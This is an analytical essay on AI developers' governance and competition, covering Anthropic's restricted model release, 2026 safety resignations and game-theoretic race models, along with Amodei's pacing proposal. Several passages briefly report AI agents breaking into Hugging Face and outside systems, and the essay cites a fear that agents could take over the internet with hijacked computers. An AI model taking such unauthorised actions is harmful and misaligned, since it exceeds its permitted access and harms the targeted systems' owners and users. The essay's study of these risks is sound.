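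Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it lost by forgoing a general release. If a general release would have raised revenue by 10% for three months, the loss would have been about $1.2bn at the company's run-rate in May. That is a lot of money to give up for safety, but it is only 0.12% of the $965bn at which investors valued the company that month, when they put in another $65bn.

Funders had other reasons not to object. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom were among the organisations with access, and the announcement advertised Anthropic's technical lead. If criminals had used the model in a serious attack, lawsuits and government orders could have cost more than the lost sales. A company that cared only about profit might therefore have made the same decision.

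Some of Anthropic's refusals to sell offered less in return. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based, which Amodei later said cost several hundred million dollars. A cost of $300m would equal about 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. But this refusal also had a commercial benefit, because it made it harder for Chinese rivals to train on Claude's answers. Anthropic also risked its business with military contractors when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Investors stayed with the company after both decisions.

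These cases refute the strongest version of the sceptical argument, in which funders leave as soon as a developer gives up income. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which funders tolerate sacrifices that don't endanger the developer's place among the leaders. Anthropic's position is close to this. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the company will accept evaluators working inside it, but will slow the development of its most advanced models only if the rest of the industry does too.

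The cases also provide little evidence in favour of Anthropic's trust. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. By then Anthropic had restricted Mythos, refused the Pentagon and cut off Chinese-owned customers. It had also narrowed its promise to hold back dangerous models. The trust may have influenced these decisions through its advice or the directors it had already chosen, but those directors couldn't have outvoted the founders and investors on the board.

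An ordinary company has turned down military work too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Their pressure was enough to make Google decide not to renew the contract, without a trust or nonprofit board forcing it to. The protest also led Google to promise not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise in February 2025, less than seven years later. To be worth having, a legal structure would have to make such commitments last longer.

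### The resignations of 2026

Several people who worked on safety decided in 2026 that their employers were not doing enough. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February and wrote that the organisation constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken".

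OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It did slow its research, but only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger considered the long-term risk of extinction high but the company's current models low-risk. His view is compatible with much of Coxon's warning, which was about where development was heading.

A few departures from companies with thousands of employees don't show how much either company spends on safety. Satisfied employees don't usually publish letters about the safety budget, and those who leave may disagree with colleagues about how serious the danger is. But the people who left had seen the companies from inside and gave up well-paid jobs to say what they thought, so their accounts deserve more weight than a company's general assurance that it takes safety seriously.

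The resignations also complicate the sceptics' third premise. In 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the company reversed a decision that endangered its growth, but in 2026 some people left because they thought growth had too much influence. Staff can therefore push a developer towards growth or away from it, depending on who works there.

In October the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. If many of them did, the companies would lose the people most likely to report a problem to a director or regulator. Their departure would matter more at Anthropic, where employees have a role in overruling the trust. The employees left to vote might be more willing to side with the founders against a cautious trust.

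### Telling the structure apart from the people

The clearest evidence that a company's legal structure protected safety would be a dispute that its executives lost. For example, OpenAI's safety committee might halt a model that Altman had approved, or Anthropic's trust might replace a director who had voted to cut the safety budget. The decision would also have to last, unlike the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman, which was reversed.

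A structure could be useful even without such disputes, because executives may drop a plan they expect the committee to reject. Drafts and minutes could reveal this, for instance if OpenAI's managers had added a month of testing before sending a model to the committee. Without those records, outsiders might not be able to tell an effective committee from an idle one.

A change of leadership would provide another test, because while Anthropic's founders are in charge, their own beliefs can explain almost any sacrifice the company makes. If they left and their successors wanted to spend less on safety, a steady safety budget would be good evidence that the trust protects safety spending.

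The reverse test is to change a company's legal structure while keeping its leaders. OpenAI's restructuring came close, because Altman stayed while the duty to put the mission first was narrowed to safety and security. If that duty matters, OpenAI should have become more commercial in other areas while its safety spending stayed the same. It began selling advertising four months later, but it had been considering doing so since at least December 2024, before the restructuring. Its safety spending before and after the change is not public.

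OpenAI could make this test possible without changing its structure. Its agreement with California requires it to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission. If those reports included the staff and computing devoted to safety, and the delays accepted for it, outsiders could see whether spending fell when it became harder to afford. The attorney general could then ask the Foundation's directors why they had allowed the drop.

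## How competition divides resources between speed and safety

A developer that says it must stay ahead is describing a problem it can't solve alone. The time and computing power it uses for safety can't go toward its next model, and a rival may use the delay to overtake it.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, argued that careful development takes time and money, and that companies lose the most by it when being first is valuable. A company that is careful alone spends that time and money and may lose the market, so every company can end up less careful than it would like to be. The argument holds only if being first is a real advantage, which the paper did not take for granted. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries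 find that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. Companies may also compete indefinitely to stay ahead, with no final winner. AI has looked like that so far, since Google arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months.

### A toy race

A toy model of a race illustrates how the number of firms can affect the balance between speed and safety. Each of *N* firms devotes a share *s* of its resources to speed and the rest to safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total speed. The chance of a safe outcome is one minus the average *s*, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

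Suppose the prize is worth 1, firm *i* chooses *s*ᵢ, and all the firms' speeds add up to *S*. The firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the chance of a safe outcome:

(*s*ᵢ/*S*) × (1 − *S*/*N*) = *s*ᵢ/*S* − *s*ᵢ/*N*.

Adding speed raises the first term at a rate of (*S* − *s*ᵢ)/*S*² and the second at a rate of 1/*N*, so the firm keeps adding speed until the two rates are equal. If every firm chooses the same *s*, then *S* = *Ns*, and the condition becomes (*N* − 1)/(*N*²*s*) = 1/*N*. This gives *s* = (*N* − 1)/*N*.

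| Firms | Share of resources put into speed | Chance of a safe outcome | Share put into speed if losers get half as much as the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 45% |

All the firms would gain from slowing down together. If four firms cut their speed from 75% to 25%, each would still win a quarter of the time, but the chance of a safe outcome would triple. A firm that slows down alone, however, is worse off. If one of the four halves its speed and the others don't react, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 25% to 34%, but the slower firm's expected payoff falls by 21% while each rival's rises by 57%. If the rivals react, they speed up to 82%, and the chance of a safe outcome rises only to 29%.

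Doubling the prize changes nothing in this race, because it doubles both what a firm can gain by taking more risk and what it can lose. The result does depend on how much losers get relative to the winner. If the winner gets *W* and each loser still gets *L*, the same steps give *s* = ((*N* − 1)/*N*) × (1 − *L*/*W*). The last column of the table shows the result when *L* is half of *W*.

A developer's business model affects how much revenue it would keep if it fell behind its competitors. Anthropic could lose much of its revenue because its customers can often leave at short notice. Google would still have its search advertising, which should put it under less pressure to rush, unless the competitor that overtakes it can also take that income. Google hurried after ChatGPT appeared partly because a chatbot could replace search.

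Firms also put less into speed when customers reward safety. Suppose that, if there is no disaster, customers pay each firm a bonus proportional to the share of its resources it spent on safety. A firm that spent everything on safety would get a bonus equal to a tenth of the prize. Four firms would then put 63% of their resources into speed instead of 75%. The bonus works only if customers can see what each firm spends on safety, and business buyers of AI mostly can't. Separately, in Tsoy's model, competition among a supplier's customers can increase their spending on safety.

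The simplified race model has no penalty for being late, so a firm without rivals in it would devote almost no resources to speed. Real developers have bills to pay and need a product to sell, so they have a reason to move quickly even without rivals.

### More firms and larger budgets

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the same trade-off more fully. In the model, firms compete to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI, once built, is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

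When enough firms compete, they race to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, quoted in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, explains that they do so because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race.

Suppose the winner of an AI race gets $100bn, a disaster costs each firm $60bn, and the risk of disaster is 40% if one particular firm stays out. That firm expects to lose $24bn if it stays out. If it joins, the risk rises to 45%, and it has a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no disaster. Its expected gain is then about $14bn and its expected loss $27bn, for a net loss of about $13bn. The firm therefore does better by joining, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

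The pressure to keep up with competitors could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. It also gives them a selfish reason to support regulation, because a rule that binds every firm frees each one from that pressure.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that, in the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few enough firms for them to expect a profit from it, but more dangerous when there are too many. We therefore can't tell whether high margins or a large share sale will improve safety without knowing how many firms are competing. Anthropic's $117.6bn of new capital, for example, could fund more safety research if only two or three firms are in the race, but faster development if there are ten.

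It isn't clear which of these describes the industry. Three or four American developers compete for the lead. Chinese developers earn far less and are less likely to win, but their cheap models reduce what the winner can charge. So they may affect the race more by making winning less valuable than by adding competitors.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the rest so they can afford both safety and progress. This would reverse the usual aim of competition policy, and with fewer competitors, firms could charge customers more. A less drastic option is a publicly funded developer that puts safety first. In the model, its caution can lead private rivals to slow down too. According to the University of Chicago, Switzerland is trying something similar.

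### When two firms can pause without a government

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In the model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is known to be safe, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

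Each firm's profit depends on both firms' progress. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 12%, and that safety knowledge improves at half of full speed.

| What the firms do | First firm's profit growth | Second firm's profit growth |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 8% a year | 8% a year |
| Both keep pace with safety | 4% a year | 4% a year |
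| Only the first races | 14% a year | −2% a year |

If racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 4% a year, two evenly matched firms are better off both pacing than both racing. That threshold is the difference between the growth rates under racing and pacing. But each firm would gain even more, for a while, by racing alone, so an agreement that is good for both can still collapse.

High risk can keep competing firms from racing. A firm that pauses lets its rival take the lead, and the leader then controls the risk alone. If the risk is high enough, the leader also prefers to stop. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms always race when risk is low and can't race forever when it is high. In between, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing more likely, but a race is still possible even when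 safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Researchers have studied a pacing strategy in which a firm that is behind keeps racing, while the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of what is safe, then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. If the firms are tied, they pause when they are slightly ahead of what is safe but keep racing when they are too far ahead. A pause doesn't remove the danger from existing models, and safety would take a long time to catch up, so an informal truce works better if it starts early.

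Funding can affect how long a firm is willing to wait for profits. A developer with large computing bills due next year, or with investors who expect a quick return, has less reason to protect its profits a decade from now. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). While it stays private, OpenAI does not have to publish quarterly reports, but it still needs investors' money.

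Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A developer that sells access to its best model reveals roughly how advanced it is, but one that keeps the model for its own research does not. The more developers earn from automating their own research, the harder it will be for them to trust each other to keep a truce.

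The firms in this model can't spend money on safety, because safety knowledge improves at the same rate whatever they do. The results therefore cover only speed, not whether two firms that agreed to slow down would use the extra time to improve safety. The firms also consider only their own lost profits. If they cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down in more cases.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

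Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure why developers go so fast. Gan modelled three competing developers in the imagined 18-month period from Gan's work on safety computing, with the same 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set one research share for all three to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall to 4.1%.

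Developers could hurry for three reasons. They prefer earlier profits to later ones, each bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and each competes with the others for a commercial prize in what Gan calls "the contest."

To separate these, Gan calculates how much another month of delay would have to reduce the danger (the sum of the monthly risks) for a developer to accept it. Developers acting as one would accept a 0.25% reduction, because the model discounts profits by 0.25% a month. Each of three rivals would count only a third of the danger, so it would need a 0.75% reduction. At the rivals' current speed, another month would reduce the danger by 8.3%, yet they still refuse it. Gan attributes the difference between 0.75% and 8.3% to the contest.

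| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Gap in risk closed by removing the contest first | Contest's average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Over 90% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 44% |

The average is lower because the causes reinforce each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger is also more willing to take risks for the prize, so removing that cause first reduces the effect attributed to the contest.

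These percentages depend heavily on how the model is set up. Gan didn't observe how much developers value winning, but chose a value that made them put half their computing into research. The contest's share therefore includes the effect of anything else that might make real developers hurry, such as a belief that the risk is low or pressure from impatient investors. Peterson's main case assumed that investors want a 15% annual return, or about 1.2% a month. With that discount rate, impatience and shared danger would account for 3.5 of the 8.3 points instead of 0.75, and the contest's share would fall from about 91% to 58%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of winning can make developers put half their computing into research.

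The 69-month pace is also extreme. Under Gan's formula for development time, the common rule would leave only about 0.06% of computing for capability research, and few investors would pay for data centres on those terms. Development would still finish within six years because the supply of computing doubles every six months.

In Gan's model, slowing down reduces risk much more than devoting more computing to safety research. If each developer raised safety's share of computing from 5% to 25% and kept racing, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Profitable developers could perhaps afford that, but their margins don't affect the result because the payoff excludes income from customers. The model therefore can't show whether customers who paid for safety would slow the race.

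Adding developers makes each one less willing to wait if total danger depends on how fast the industry moves and not on the number of firms. If each developer instead adds a fixed danger of its own, each may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Open publication could have the opposite effect. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would make everyone's models more dangerous, including its own. In Gan's model, developers then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers release openly only after a delay and keep much of their research private. Publication also removes much of the income that pays for research, as Z.ai's experience suggests, but Gan's model leaves out how developers fund their next AI model.

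### Signs of a race inside the companies

Nobody has tested these models of competition against developers' budgets, but some developers' decisions resemble those the models describe. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new AI models, compared with months for earlier ones. People involved in the testing blamed competition. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. Both competition and efficiency could have shortened the testing.

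Written policies are better evidence because they mention competitors directly. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic currently promises to hold back dangerous models only while it is ahead. Both safety policies therefore depend partly on what other companies do. In the toy race, four firms reasoning this way can all end up much less careful than any of them wants.

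Competition can't explain every lapse. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. The executives may have been in a hurry, or they may have thought the warnings were wrong.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

Anthropic's chief executive accepts much of this analysis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that developers slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He argued that progress has been much faster since the summer because AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of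 hijacked computers.

The proposal would not stop companies from training models. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. That is far less time than the four extra years in Gan's common rule. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak to show how dangerous models might fail.

The plan has three parts. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. According to the essay, limits on speed require the whole industry to take part, and some kinds of coordination also need government support because they are legally difficult. Antitrust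 law, for example, restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. The essay's position matches Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1, that the company will slow down on its most advanced models only if others do.

Whether that position is reasonable depends on how rivals would react if Anthropic slowed down alone, and the models disagree.

| Model | What rivals do when one firm slows down |
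|---|---|
| Toy race | Speed up, if there are more than two firms |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Slow down too, if the commitment is believable |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Keep racing if the risk is low; eventually pause if it is high |
| Gan | Slow part of the way in the main case; the response depends on the prize |

Gan finds that one developer's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule, even if rivals partly slow down too. This supports Anthropic's position that industry-wide limits are better. It doesn't show that slowing down alone would be useless, and if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, a believable commitment to do so could even leave the company better off. The evaluators would help because they could confirm to others that Anthropic had slowed down.

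Dave Karpf, a historian of technology and media scholar, objects to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in front, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy the leader waits while its rival catches up. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to prefer an agreement over pausing alone. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who would not gain from preserving Anthropic's lead, also welcomed the proposal. A common rule can benefit every firm in the race, so their support is little evidence of anyone's motives.

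### An accord without a speed limit

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia joined President Trump on 29 September in signing a weaker agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal safety controls, a team inside each company to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

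Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each developer still gains as much as before from going faster. This conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, but it is hard to dispute. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work. They could also make a truce easier if auditors told other companies how advanced each developer's unreleased models were. But as Mascellino describes the accord, the auditors report to each developer's own board.

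Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer, which he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This works like the customers' bonus in the toy race, except that scarce researchers provide the reward. This is one executive's account of rivals' behaviour, and the method applies only to practices that job candidates know and care about. Amodei also admits that it works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

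In November, Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace of development. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. This goes further than the September promise, but he still wants rules that bind everyone.

An American law that slowed AI development would leave Chinese developers free to continue. The best open models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a one-year American slowdown would last three times as long as that lead. The lead might last longer than four months, because Chinese developers are short of chips and learn partly from American models, which would also improve more slowly. Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking an agreement on safety. The restrictions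 make a slowdown less risky for American companies, but they may also make China less willing to join one.
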